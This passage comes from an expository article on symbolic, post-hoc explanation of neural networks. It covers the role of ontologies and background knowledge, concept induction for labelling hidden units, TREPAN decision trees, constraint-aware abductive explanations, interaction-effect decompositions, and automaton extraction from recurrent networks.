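# Symbolic explanations of neural networks without an ontology

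## What does background knowledge do in a symbolic explanation?

A symbolic explanation of a neural network describes the network's behaviour in discrete symbols combined by logic, such as "If the picture contains a bed and a night table, the network outputs *bedroom*." A trained network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and a person can read every number in it without learning why it classified a particular picture as a bedroom. Post-hoc explanation methods look for a description that people can read, without changing the trained network.

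Rule extraction, a long-established family of methods, turns a network into if-then rules over its inputs. Each rule is readable, but there are usually many of them. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, argued that people have trouble understanding such rule sets because they are so large, and proposed using background knowledge to shorten them. Background knowledge is whatever an explanation method receives besides the network and its data, such as concept names, labels on the examples, a hierarchy of concepts, or constraints on what can occur together. Its most developed form is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts with stated relations between them, written so that a program can reason over it.

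Most domains have no suitable ontology. How much this matters depends on what an ontology contributes to an explanation. It contributes several things, which need not all come from one source.

### Activations, predicates and class expressions

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. The activation changes with the picture the network is given. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, units in the early layers tend to respond to lines, stripes, textures and colours, and units near the output to faces, boxes or roads. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) therefore searched for nameable units in a layer near the output.

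Logic deals with statements that are true or false, and an activation is a quantity, so it must be turned into a predicate before logic can use it. A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of an input. For example, "contains a bed" is a predicate of pictures. "Unit 54 is active" is also a predicate once someone chooses the activation above which the unit counts as active, and a different cut-off gives a different predicate. A rule has the form "if these predicates are true of the input, so is that one."

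Rules of this simple sort, which logicians call propositional, treat each predicate as a single unit, so they cannot describe the bed further, for instance as a bed with a pillow on it. Class expressions can add this kind of detail. A class expression is a logical description of a set of things, written in one of a family of languages called description logics. *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* gives the example Male ⊓ ∃has_child.(Female ⊓ ∀has_child.Rich), which describes the fathers who have a daughter whose children are all rich. Male, Female and Rich are classes, has_child is a role (a relation between two things), and the symbols ⊓, ∃ and ∀ combine these into more complex classes.

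| Expression | What belongs to the class |
|---|---|
| Road | roads |
| ¬Road | everything that is not a road |
| Closed ⊓ Short | things that are both closed and short |
| Window ⊔ Door | things that are windows or doors |
| ∃contains.Road | things that contain at least one road |
| ∀contains.¬Floor | things that contain no floor |

An ontology in such a language contains general statements, which relate classes to each other ("every road is a self-connected object"), and particular statements, which put individual things into classes or relate them to each other ("road1 is a road", "picture p1 contains road1"). A program called a reasoner can then derive unstated facts, such as that p1 contains a self-connected object. Ontologies are usually written in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium.

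Two checks are common in this field, fidelity and the confirmation test. Fidelity is how often an explanation predicts the same output as the network it explains. A rule set that agrees with the network on 95 of 100 inputs has a fidelity of 95%, even if both are wrong on half of them. The confirmation test checks the label given to a single unit. Researchers feed the network new inputs that fit the label and count how many activate the unit.

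### Four jobs

Background knowledge supplies names, links examples to those names, generalises through a hierarchy, and rules out impossible combinations. A good ontology with labelled data attached does all four, so it is easy to overlook that they are separate.

One role of background knowledge is to supply names. A method without them can still produce correct logic, but a reader may learn almost nothing from a rule such as "If unit 12 and unit 40 are active, the output is class 3", even if it describes the network perfectly. The available names also limit what an explanation can express. Some labelling methods draw on a list of 20,000 common English words, which Dalal and colleagues consider too coarse for specialised fields such as gene studies or medical diagnosis. They instead use a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.

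A person or program has to record which objects each example contains, such as whether a picture includes a road. Sarker and colleagues tried the procedure on six photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes that comes with lists of the objects in each picture. Three outdoor warehouses served as positive examples and three indoor warehouses as negative ones. The vocabulary came from SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, which has about 25,000 general terms. The researchers made each photograph and each listed object an individual in the ontology and connected them with a single role, "contains". Where SUMO had no class for an object, they created one and inserted it at a suitable place. They assumed that a network had produced the scene categories but did not run one, so the experiment shows that the logic can be run, but not whether it describes a real network.

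A further run, which compared eight market pictures with pictures of warehouses and workrooms, showed what happens when a link is missing. The search returned ∃contains.SentientAgent, meaning that market pictures contain somebody. One of the warehouse pictures also contains somebody, a man driving a forklift, but the annotations left him out. With a complete list of objects, the expression would have failed on that picture, so it looked perfect only because of the gap in the labels. Sarker and colleagues take a hopeful view of this, since a person reviewing the explanation might notice the missed man and correct the system. That is reasonable for twenty pictures, but nobody will look through thousands.

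Generalisation is the job that people usually have in mind when they ask for an ontology. Sarker and colleagues illustrate it with a toy case. Suppose that rule extraction has produced two rules for a network:

p₁ ∧ q → r
p₂ ∧ q → r

(The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow "implies".) Suppose also that p₁ stands for oak, p₂ for maple and p for tree. Background knowledge then contributes p₁ → p and p₂ → p, oaks are trees and maples are trees, and the two rules shrink to one:

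p ∧ q → r

Using one rule instead of two shortens the explanation only slightly here, but the reduction could be large for a network whose rules mention forty species. The short rule does not follow from the original ones, however. Anyone who knows that oaks and maples are trees can derive both original rules from the short rule, but the short rule also covers birches, which neither original rule mentioned. The two versions are equivalent only if oaks and maples are the only trees among the possible inputs. A hierarchy therefore adds a guess about inputs that the original rules left open. Sometimes that guess is the point of the explanation ("the network has learned *tree*") and sometimes it is false, and we cannot tell which by logic alone.

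The warehouse pictures show that background knowledge can produce both useful and awkward explanations. DL-Learner, the program that searched for class expressions, returned ten that separated the outdoor pictures from the indoor ones. Several only repeated objects already listed for the outdoor pictures, such as a window, a road or a building. Others generalised, using terms that appear in no object list, such as "transitway" and "land area". Another was ∃contains.SelfConnectedObject, where a self-connected object is any object that does not consist of disconnected parts. This expression counts as a solution because SUMO places roads under that class, but it seems unlikely to help anyone.

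A hierarchy also brings in its makers' opinions about how to categorize things. The search separated warehouses from workrooms with the explanation "contains neither furniture nor industrial supply". "No furniture" alone failed to separate them because, as Sarker and colleagues found, SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. An ontology that did would have led to a different explanation of the same classifications.

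Ruling out impossible combinations is the least familiar of the jobs, and the clearest account of it comes from work on tables rather than pictures. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, study explanations with a guarantee. For a given prediction they look for a set of input features whose values force that prediction whatever values the remaining features take, and from which no feature can be dropped. In symbols, for an input v with predicted class c, the set X has to satisfy

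for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then the model assigns x to class c.

The running example is a simplified version of a well-known income dataset. The model predicts "$50,000 or more" for a married man with a high-school education who works in sales and whose "relationship" value is "husband". The guaranteed explanation needs all four features (education, marital status, occupation and relationship). The guarantee must hold for "every input x", which includes every combination of values, even unmarried husbands. Marital status is in the explanation partly to exclude these impossible cases. If we add the constraint that a husband is married, we can drop marital status and keep the same guarantee with the other three features.

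The same constraint also improves answers to the opposite question of what would have to change for the prediction to change. Without it, "marital status alone" is one of the correct answers, because the calculation again allows for an unmarried husband. These calculations need a model that translates exactly into logic. Yu and colleagues used decision lists, boosted trees and binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values.

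The researchers got the rule that husbands are married from the table itself, without an ontology. They dropped the outcome column, treated each remaining feature in turn as the thing to predict, and listed short rules that had no exceptions in the data. This takes little work and is possible in any domain with a table, but it assumes, as they state, that the data are trustworthy. A rule without exceptions in one dataset can have many outside it, and an explanation that relies on such a rule is then unreliable too. Partly for this reason, their method also reports which rules an explanation used, so that a person who doubts one can inspect it.

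### Concept induction

The most direct way to put an ontology to work on a network is concept induction, the search for a class expression that covers given positive examples and excludes given negative ones. Dalal and colleagues define it as follows. The inputs are

- a set P of positive examples,
- a set N of negative examples,
- a knowledge base K, in which every member of P and N occurs as an individual.

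The output is a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and
K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N.

The sign ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that E(p) must be true whenever everything in K is true. The struck-through sign means that this entailment fails, not that K entails that E(p) is false. A negative example only requires that K not entail E(p). The man on the forklift was missed because K contained no record of a person in the picture, although it also contained no statement that the picture was free of people.

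Michalski's trains, a classic exercise, shows what class expressions add to plain rules. The task is to say what distinguishes one group of drawn trains from another. Each train is an individual, the role hasCar connects it to its cars, and each car belongs to classes such as Open, Closed, Short or Rectangular. DL-Learner finds ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short), where the brackets mean that the same car must be both closed and short. A train with one long closed car and one short open car therefore does not qualify, but a rule built from the two predicates "has a closed car" and "has a short car" would accept it.

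Whether E explains a network depends entirely on how P and N were chosen. If P contains the pictures that the network calls "warehouse" and N contains the others, E describes the network's output. If P contains the pictures that activate a particular unit, E is a proposed label for that unit. The search is the same in both cases and has no access to the network's weights.

Often no expression fits perfectly, and the program then returns approximations with a score. Dalal and colleagues use a score called coverage:

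coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

Z₁ is the set of positive examples for which K entails E, Z₂ is the set of negative examples for which it does not, and the bars denote the size of a set. Coverage is the share of all examples that E classifies correctly, so a perfect expression scores 1.

Coverage is easy to overrate. Suppose P has 10 pictures and N has 990. An expression that applies to nothing gets all the positives wrong and all the negatives right, and scores 0.99. These numbers are made up, but strong activation of a unit is rarer than weak activation, and Dalal and colleagues mention that their positive sets were smaller than their negative sets. Across the 50 units they labelled, coverage never fell below 0.961. The label "paper towels, jar" scored 0.999 for its unit, but none of 87 new pictures found under that label activated the unit. The unit with the lowest coverage, labelled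 "fire escape", activated on 77% of new fire-escape pictures. High coverage shows that an expression fits the examples at hand, most of which are negative, but showing anything more requires new pictures.

The programs search differently. DL-Learner uses a reasoner and is biased toward short expressions. According to Dalal and colleagues, it does not quite handle a hierarchy of two million classes, so they used a heuristic system named ECII instead. ECII is not always faster, though. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018), which introduced ECII, reports at least one task on which both programs found perfect solutions and DL-Learner finished much sooner.

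### One unit, from label to confirmation

Dalal and colleagues examined a ResNet50V2, a standard convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, including bathroom, kitchen, highway, skyscraper and street. It classified 86% of the validation pictures correctly. The researchers analyzed the 64 units in a layer near its output one by one. Unit 1 is a good example because every step of its analysis is documented.

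They fed 1,370 ADE20K photographs to the network and recorded the highest activation that unit 1 reached on any of them. They put pictures with at least 80% of that maximum in P and pictures with at most 20% in N, including those that did not activate the unit at all. They left out the rest, so the label is based on the extremes. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues call the two thresholds their "best guess" in a longer journal version, *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*.

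The knowledge base K consisted of the Wikipedia hierarchy and the photographs. The researchers connected them using the object lists that come with ADE20K, matching each object's name to a class with exactly the same spelling. A photograph with "door" on its list therefore contains a member of the class "door". These lists were used only in the search for labels, and the network never received them, in training or afterwards. K did not include the scene categories, so the search could not return "street" just because a photograph was filed under "street".

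ECII's best expression for unit 1 was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. The second-ranked answer was also "cross_walk". The third was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993, so the search alone gave little reason to prefer "cross_walk" to "bushes, bush".

New pictures gave a better test of the label "cross_walk". The researchers collected 233 pictures by searching Google Images for the label and used 186 of them in the confirmation test. Of those 186, 165 (88.7%) activated unit 1, compared with 28.9% of the pictures found under all the other units' labels. The researchers count a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own pictures activate the unit, so "cross_walk" passed. Pictures found under "bushes, bush" activated the unit 48% of the time, well above 28.9% but far below the 80% threshold.

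Of the remaining 47 crosswalk pictures, which were used for a statistical comparison, 43 activated the unit. The average activation was 4.17 for the crosswalk pictures and 0.67 for the others, whose median was zero. A Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the activations to check whether one group tends to have higher values, gave a probability below 0.00001 that such a difference would arise by chance.

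Most of the displayed crosswalk pictures that did not activate the unit were computer graphics, whereas ADE20K consists of photographs, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. Some pictures from the searches for "central reservation", "road, car" and "fire hydrant" did activate it. Dalal and colleagues conjecture that other road elements also activate the unit. Perhaps "cross_walk" is a somewhat narrow name for a unit that responds to roads in general and most strongly to striped ones, and the numbers do not rule this out.

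The table captions in the 2024 paper define "activates" as exceeding 80% of the unit's maximum. The journal version, however, lists almost identical figures for the crosswalk unit (88.8% of crosswalk pictures and 28.2% of other pictures) under "activation above zero", and the median of zero for the other pictures fits that reading better. If so, the label came from pictures that activated the unit very strongly, but it passed a test that counted any activation above zero. A stricter cut-off makes the unit look far more selective. In the journal version, Dalal and colleagues report that the share of other pictures that activate it falls from 28.2% to 6.8% when the cut-off is 20% of the maximum, and to 0.5% at 60%. The share of crosswalk pictures must also fall from 88.8%, but the table does not show by how much.

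The researchers acknowledge that the 80% rule is somewhat arbitrary, but *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) still applies it. The rule also doesn't account for how often other pictures activate the unit, which *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) aims to address.

For this unit at least, the labels on the pictures seem to have helped more than the ontology. The hierarchy supplied the name, but the links between pictures and classes came from ADE20K's object lists, which are the product of human labelling. Without those lists, the two million classes would have had no connection to the pictures. Generalisation was available, but it seems to have played little part in this label, because "cross_walk" is about as specific as the objects on the lists. K contained only a hierarchy and no constraints, so it could not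 rule out impossible combinations.

### What "without an ontology" can mean

The phrase covers three situations, and they leave different jobs undone.

In the mildest case, there is a general ontology but none for the domain. The crosswalk example belongs here, since nobody built the Wikipedia hierarchy for traffic scenes or for neural networks. A general source supplies plenty of names and generalisations, but researchers still have to link the domain to it and add the terms it lacks, like the classes that Sarker and colleagues had to add to SUMO. They also need experiments to find out how well a borrowed hierarchy works. Street furniture is an easy case because encyclopedias and photographers use the same words for it.

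Some settings have labelled examples but no ontology. Network Dissection, a method for convolutional networks, needs only these examples. It compares the parts of a picture where a unit's activation exceeds a threshold with the areas that annotators have marked as "sky", "wood" or "wheel". Later researchers extended the method to logical combinations of such labels. The labels provide names and links but no hierarchy, so oak and maple cannot be generalised to "tree" unless an annotator has marked trees. The extended method can still give "oak or maple", which is longer than "tree" and does not cover birches. Many tables also provide names and links without a hierarchy, since the column headings are names and each cell links a row to one. As the husband rule shows, even constraints can be derived from the data.

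Some domains have neither. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) studied what the units of crop-image classifiers respond to in patches that show mostly background. Farm image collections rarely come with marked objects, so they had nothing to look up or link and measured the pictures instead. They used standard formulas to give each patch a value for properties such as contrast, entropy, coarseness and texture direction. They then divided these values into ranges, wrote the ranges into an OWL knowledge graph, and ran DL-Learner on it as they would on any other ontology.

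Here the names come from mathematics and the links are calculated, so neither needs an annotator. But the vocabulary is limited. An expression can state that a unit responds to patches of high entropy, which has an exact meaning anyone can check. However, a grower who asks whether the network relied on the leaf or the soil behind it gets an answer about texture, and has to work out alone which of the two it reflects.

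## What can be explained with the input features alone?

When a network's inputs are the columns of a table, they already have names that people use. A rule such as "If the applicant has no credit history and earns less than €20,000, the network rejects the loan" is a complete explanation in those terms. Several families of methods explain networks using only the input features. How much a reader learns from them depends mainly on what a single input stands for.

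*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 132 extraction methods, distinguishes local from distributed representations. In a local representation, each number measures something identifiable, such as a person's age, whereas in a distributed one, a number means almost nothing without its neighbours. Table columns are local, and words mostly are too, although the meaning of "bank" depends on context. Pixels and audio samples are distributed. "The pixel in row 14, column 9 is brighter than 0.5" is an exact predicate, but it is true of some pictures of cats, lorries and skies. It may also become false if the camera moves slightly, even though the picture still shows the same cat. An audio sample is even less informative, because it is only one of thousands of air pressure readings taken every second.

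### Growing a tree from the network's outputs

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, describes a whole network as a decision tree, a flow chart of tests that ends in a predicted class. It uses only the network's outputs, not its weights, so it works for any classifier.

1. The network classifies the training examples, and its outputs replace the true labels.
2. All the examples start together in one node, the root.
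3. TREPAN picks the node where a further split promises the largest improvement. It generates additional examples that meet every condition on the path to that node, and the network classifies these as well.
4. TREPAN compares the possible tests, such as "income above €50,000", and adopts the one that best separates the network's outputs.
5. Each branch becomes a new node. A node stays as it is once nearly all its examples have the same output, and the whole process stops when the tree reaches a size limit.

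The additional examples distinguish TREPAN from ordinary tree learning. An ordinary tree has less data in each node as it grows. If it starts with 1,000 examples, a node has about 31 left after five even splits. TREPAN can always generate more examples because the network can label any input, but these are only as realistic as the distribution they are drawn from.

To compare tests, TREPAN generally uses information gain:

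IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σⱼ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) · H(Sⱼ)

S is the set of examples in the node, and Sⱼ contains those with value j of feature X. H is entropy, a measure of how mixed the outputs are. It is 0 when all outputs are the same and 1 when two classes are evenly mixed. Suppose the network accepts four of the eight loan applicants in a node. If credit history separates the accepted from the rejected perfectly, its gain is 1. If gender gives two groups of four, with three acceptances in one and one in the other, each group has an entropy of 0.81 and the gain is 0.19, so TREPAN splits on credit history.

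### What did readers lose without an ontology?

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, changed this choice. They assumed that people understand general concepts more easily than specific ones, and reduced a feature's gain according to how specific its concept is in an ontology:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of subconcepts of X) / log(number of subconcepts in the ontology)

IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) · IG(X, S)

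The example ontology yields 13 subconcepts. "Loan applicant" has two of them and an information content (IC) of 0.73, so a feature tied to it keeps 27% of its information gain. A feature tied to "entity", which has twelve, keeps nearly all of its gain. A feature missing from the ontology gets an adjusted gain (IG′) of zero and cannot appear in the tree.

With invented IC values of 0.9 for credit history and 0.2 for gender, the weighted gains for the eight applicants above would be 0.10 and 0.15, so the tree would split on gender. Something similar happened in the researchers' own small loan tree. It used gender first because gender is more abstract in the ontology than being married or self-employed, and it left out credit history and education because the ontology had no concepts for them. Someone checking the network for discrimination could easily conclude from this tree that the network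 decides by gender first. That may be true, but the order of the tests depends partly on the ontology, so it is poor evidence either way.

The user study is still one of the few direct measurements of how an ontology affects readers. The researchers trained one small network on loan decisions and another on heart disease, and wrote an ontology of just under 30 classes for each domain. They then extracted six trees from each network, one with the ontology and one without it at each of three sizes (small, medium and large). Their 63 volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances, of whom 34 saw the loan trees and 29 saw the heart trees. Of all 63, 28 had a doctorate and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees.

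The volunteers classified a described case with a tree and judged statements such as "You are a male; your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan." *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021), a longer report, adds two tasks, comparing two trees side by side and finding an action that would change an unwelcome decision. Both papers have the same participants and test statistics, so they apparently report one experiment rather than a replication.

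| Task | Measure | Without ontology | With ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | Correct | 87% | 94% |
| | Mean time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Judge a statement | Correct | 78% | 90% |
| | Mean time | 28.4 s | 21.3 s |
| Find an action | Correct | 49% | 67% |
| | Mean time | 117.5 s | 57.8 s |

People also felt more confident with the ontology trees and rated them easier to understand. In the side-by-side comparison, they preferred the small and medium ontology trees, but preferred the large ones only for loans. The improvement in finding an action was also clear only for loans. Times varied widely between people (the 43.3-second average has a standard deviation of 65.4 seconds). The earlier paper gives different times for judging statements, 35.9 and 26.6 seconds, but the difference is in the same direction. Using the ontology reduced average fidelity only slightly, from 92.75% to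 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease.

Readers did noticeably better with the ontology trees, but it is less clear that background knowledge was the reason. These trees contain column names and thresholds, like the others, and never replace several specific concepts with a general one. The ontology only influenced which columns TREPAN picked. A person who crossed out the obscure columns beforehand might have achieved the same, and the study had no such tree for comparison. It also had only one pair of trees for each size and domain, so peculiarities of twelve particular trees could explain part of the difference. The advantage did remain after Confalonieri and colleagues accounted for differences in the trees' complexity.

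When a table has readable columns, the lack of an ontology seems to be a moderate loss for the reader, and choosing the columns carefully may recover some of it.

### Guarantees and impossible people

A tree with a fidelity of 92% disagrees with the network in about one case in twelve, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are. The abductive explanations of Yu and colleagues avoid this problem because they are guaranteed to be correct about the network. Without constraints, however, they must also hold for impossible people, such as an unmarried husband.

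Let φ(x) mean that input x satisfies all known constraints. The set X of features now only has to satisfy

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and φ(x), then the model assigns x to class c.

Adding constraints in this way can never make a sufficient set insufficient, because constraints only remove inputs from the check. If X is sufficient without them, every input that agrees with v on X is in class c, including every such input that satisfies φ. Some features of X may now be superfluous, and removing them one by one for as long as the condition holds leaves a minimal set inside X. Every explanation found without constraints therefore contains one that is valid with them and at most as long.

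The proof does not assume that φ is true. A false constraint shortens explanations just as well as a true one, but the guarantee covers only inputs that satisfy φ, and if φ is false, some real people do not satisfy it. In an example from the paper, a list of rules predicts "$50,000 or more" for anyone married, then "less than $50,000" for any remaining man who is not a husband, and "$50,000 or more" for everybody else. For a separated man whose relationship value is "not in family", the list predicts "less than $50,000", and the explanation is his marital status, relationship and sex. Yu and colleagues then add the constraint that men who are not in a family are separated, which holds in their six-row sample table. Relationship and sex are now enough to explain the prediction. But a married man can live apart from his family. He would have both features in the short explanation, and the list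 would predict "$50,000 or more" for him.

Even a true constraint can produce a correct explanation that is mostly about the domain and very little about the classifier. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when at least two of the features a, b and c equal 1, and the input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. Without constraints, the only explanation is "a and b are 1". If we add the constraint that a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0, then "c is 0" becomes a valid explanation on its own, even though a zero can only count against the output 1 in this classifier.

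By contrast, constraints can only lengthen explanations of what would have to change. If any combination of values is allowed, changing the separated man's status to "married" flips the prediction. Under the constraint, his relationship value has to change too. If the constraint is true, the longer answer is better because it describes somebody who could exist.

Yu and colleagues mined their constraints from 62 versions of 24 public datasets. With rules limited to five conditions, they obtained an average of 1,964 per dataset, and the search finished within 30 seconds for 59 of the 62. The rules' average accuracy on held-out rows exceeded 99%. Even so, if nearly 2,000 rules each fail on a little under 1% of new rows, the average new row breaks about 18 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual rows, and any one explanation relies on only some of the rules. The method finds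 those rules by removing them one at a time and checking whether the explanation still holds. If a row breaks a rule that its explanation relies on, the guarantee no longer applies to that explanation.

The effect on length was large. The table gives the average size of the shortest explanations for two datasets, Adult (incomes) and COMPAS (criminal reoffending).

| Dataset and model | Features that force the prediction, before → after | Features that must change, before → after |
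|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| Adult, binarised network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
| COMPAS, decision list | 5.65 → 3.74 | 1.01 → 1.15 |
| COMPAS, boosted trees | 3.91 → 3.09 | 1.06 → 1.15 |
| COMPAS, binarised network | 4.40 → 2.79 | 1.19 → 1.30 |

Constraints also matter for judging other methods. LIME, SHAP and Anchor are popular explainers that estimate which features matter, but they don't guarantee that their explanations are correct. One can check an explanation by fixing the features it names and searching for an input that gets a different prediction. Without constraints, the search can refute an explanation with an impossible input, such as an unmarried husband. Yu and colleagues report that the estimated correctness of all three explainers may improve significantly when the search respects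 the mined rules, so earlier checks probably counted some correct explanations as wrong.

This does not carry over to pictures. One obstacle is size, since the binarised networks in these experiments had at most 64 units in any hidden layer. Another is that "every input" for an image classifier includes every pattern of noise, and nobody knows how to write down the rules that separate photographs from noise. The explanation is therefore a list of pixels, with a guarantee that mostly covers pictures no camera would take.

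### Adding up the effects of combinations

An abductive explanation is all or nothing: a set of features either forces the prediction or it doesn't. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, work with amounts instead. They choose nine or ten parts of an input, such as phrases of a prompt or patches of a picture, and mask them in every possible combination by substituting a neutral value. For each combination they record a score, for example how strongly the network favours the correct class. They then write the score of a masked input x′ as a sum:

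h(x′) = Σ I_S^and · [all parts in S are visible] + Σ I_S^or · [at least one part in S is visible]

The sums run over sets S of parts. A bracket equals 1 if its statement is true of x′ and 0 otherwise, and each I is a numerical effect that the procedure has to find.

Suppose a network scores how positive a review is, and the words we mask are "good" and "not". The numbers in this example are invented.

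| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −1 |
| both | −3 |

With "and" terms alone, "good" has an effect of 2 and "not" has an effect of −1. The pair's effect is what remains when both words are visible, −3 − 2 + 1 = −4, so the three effects add up to −3. The −4 is easy to interpret as the effect of the phrase "not good" beyond that of its separate words.

The same calculation works for any number of parts. If v(T) is the score when exactly the parts in T are visible, then

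I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

reproduces every score exactly. It does so for any scores whatsoever, including those of a network with random weights or of somebody rolling dice. Zhang and colleagues treat the close match on all masked inputs, which they name universal matching, as one of two signs that the logical model is faithful. By itself it is algebra, and it says nothing about whether a network has symbolic patterns in it. What carries the evidence is sparsity, the finding that a few effects are enough.

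The "or" terms help here because a single "or" effect can replace three "and" effects when either of two words raises the score to 1 and both together leave it at 1. But they also make the explanation ambiguous. The four scores in the table follow equally well from −3 for "not", −2 for both words together, and +2 for at least one of them. Each version has three effects whose absolute sizes add up to 7. The fitting procedure minimises that sum, so it does not favour either version, even though "good" has an effect of its own only in the first.

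Zhang and colleagues measured sparsity in image classifiers, in language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and in a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. They count an effect as salient if it exceeds 2% of the average difference in score between the full and the fully masked input. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of 2,048 candidates (1,024 for the shapes, which had nine parts), and larger models were about as sparse as smaller ones. The sum of the 100 strongest effects still tracked the scores of all masked inputs closely, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. This is a real regularity, since 100 numbers replace 1,024, but 100 weighted combinations are still a long explanation for one prediction.

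The paper also claims to prove that the effects are sparse if the average score with k parts visible rises with k and does so smoothly, without sudden changes of slope. Both conditions are plausible for a well-trained network, and the researchers report that they hold for most inputs. But they are not sufficient for sparsity. If 22 of the 45 pairs among ten parts gain an additional effect of +1 and another 22 gain one of −1, the averages don't change, because every pair is visible equally often. The conditions therefore still hold despite the 44 added effects.

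The derivation deals with this through an extra factor. Its upper bound on the number of salient effects is

U = M / (η · ε)

M depends only on the averages, ε is the threshold for salience, and η lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller the more the effects cancel. Zhang and colleagues measured η rather than deriving it, and found a mean of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. For a score scaled to about 1 and an ε of 0.02, an η of 0.376 means that each unit of M allows about 133 salient effects. M is a 95th percentile over randomly generated averages, so it is not a worst case. The theory therefore makes sparsity plausible when cancellation is limited, and experiments have to show that cancellation is limited.

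The sums are only as readable as their parts. For prompts, the researchers selected meaningful phrases by hand, and for faces they marked features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, so people supplied the names in both cases. For ordinary photographs, the parts were the ten most active blocks of a five-by-five grid, and a label like "block 7 and block 12 together" gives a location in the picture but not what is there.

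The named face parts also made it possible to compare effects across pictures. A dictionary of the 100 most frequent effects covered 83.0% of the salient ones in pictures of people with glasses. This is weaker evidence of shared patterns than it seems, because nine parts have only 81 single and pairwise effects of both kinds, and a dictionary of 100 could hold them all. Zhang and colleagues concede that the sum is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

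### Hidden units as clauses over pixels

*CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tries to rebuild the last hidden layer of image classifiers using logical rules over pixels. The networks have binary weights, and the layer has 256 units, each of which the paper treats as on or off. For every unit, it trains a Tsetlin machine, a learning method that produces a set of clauses. Each clause joins simple conditions with "and", and counts for or against the unit being on. The conditions are brightness thresholds, such as "this pixel has at least three eighths of full brightness", or their negations.

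Each unit has 50 clauses, so a network has 12,800. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image with eight bits per pixel, there are 6,272 conditions from which to build the clauses. In the paper's terms, these conditions are named features, which is true in the sense that each has a definite position and threshold.

Chan and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the share of hidden units whose on-off state the clauses reproduce, not agreement with the network's output. On test images, fidelity ranged from 67.8% to 86.0% across five datasets and two types of network. Always guessing each unit's more common state gets between 61% and 74%, depending on the dataset, so the 73.1% achieved with one of the networks on street-view house numbers is hardly better than guessing.

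They also fed the rebuilt units into the network's original final layer and used its output as the classification. The table shows the results for the network with binary weights and activations.

| Pictures | Network's accuracy | Hidden units reproduced | Accuracy from rebuilt units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.98% | 84.31% | 84.68% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 87.83% | 85.10% | 78.41% |
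| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 96.93% | 73.71% | 58.80% |

Switching from exact activations to on-off states did not reduce accuracy here, because the final layer uses only the signs. All of the accuracy loss comes from the clauses, which get about 40 of the 256 units wrong for a digit and about 67 for a Japanese character.

Coarser inputs gave higher figures. With one bit per pixel, Chan and colleagues report that the clauses reproduced up to 87.5% of the units for house numbers and 92.1% for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The main runs, with eight bits, reached about 71% on CIFAR10. The researchers suggest that more bits mean a larger space to search in the same training time, but their four-bit runs still reached 91.5%, so this is unlikely to be the whole reason. Every figure comes from a single training run, and it would be unwise to rely on the higher ones until someone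 explains the gap.

CRISP's most readable result is a map made by pooling the conditions from all the clauses and drawing them at their positions. For a handwritten zero, the negated conditions fill the background and the hole in the middle, which is sensible and easy to see at a glance. But no clause contains the word "hole", so a person has to recognise the hole by looking at the map.

### States without names

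Sequences are a case in between because their symbols, such as letters or words, are often readable, but the network's response to a symbol depends on what came before it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of numbers as its memory. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) replaces that vector with the states of a finite automaton, a diagram in which each symbol leads along an arrow from one state to the next.

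"Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples" uses L*, a classic algorithm by Dana Angluin. L* requires checking whether the network accepts particular strings, which is done by running the network on them. It also requires checking whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, finding a string on which they differ. Equivalence can't be checked exactly for a large network, so the researchers compare the automaton with a second, rough model made by dividing the network's memory vectors into regions. When the automaton and the rough model disagree on a string, the researchers run the network on that string. Either the automaton was wrong and L* corrects it, or the regions were too coarse and the method divides them further.

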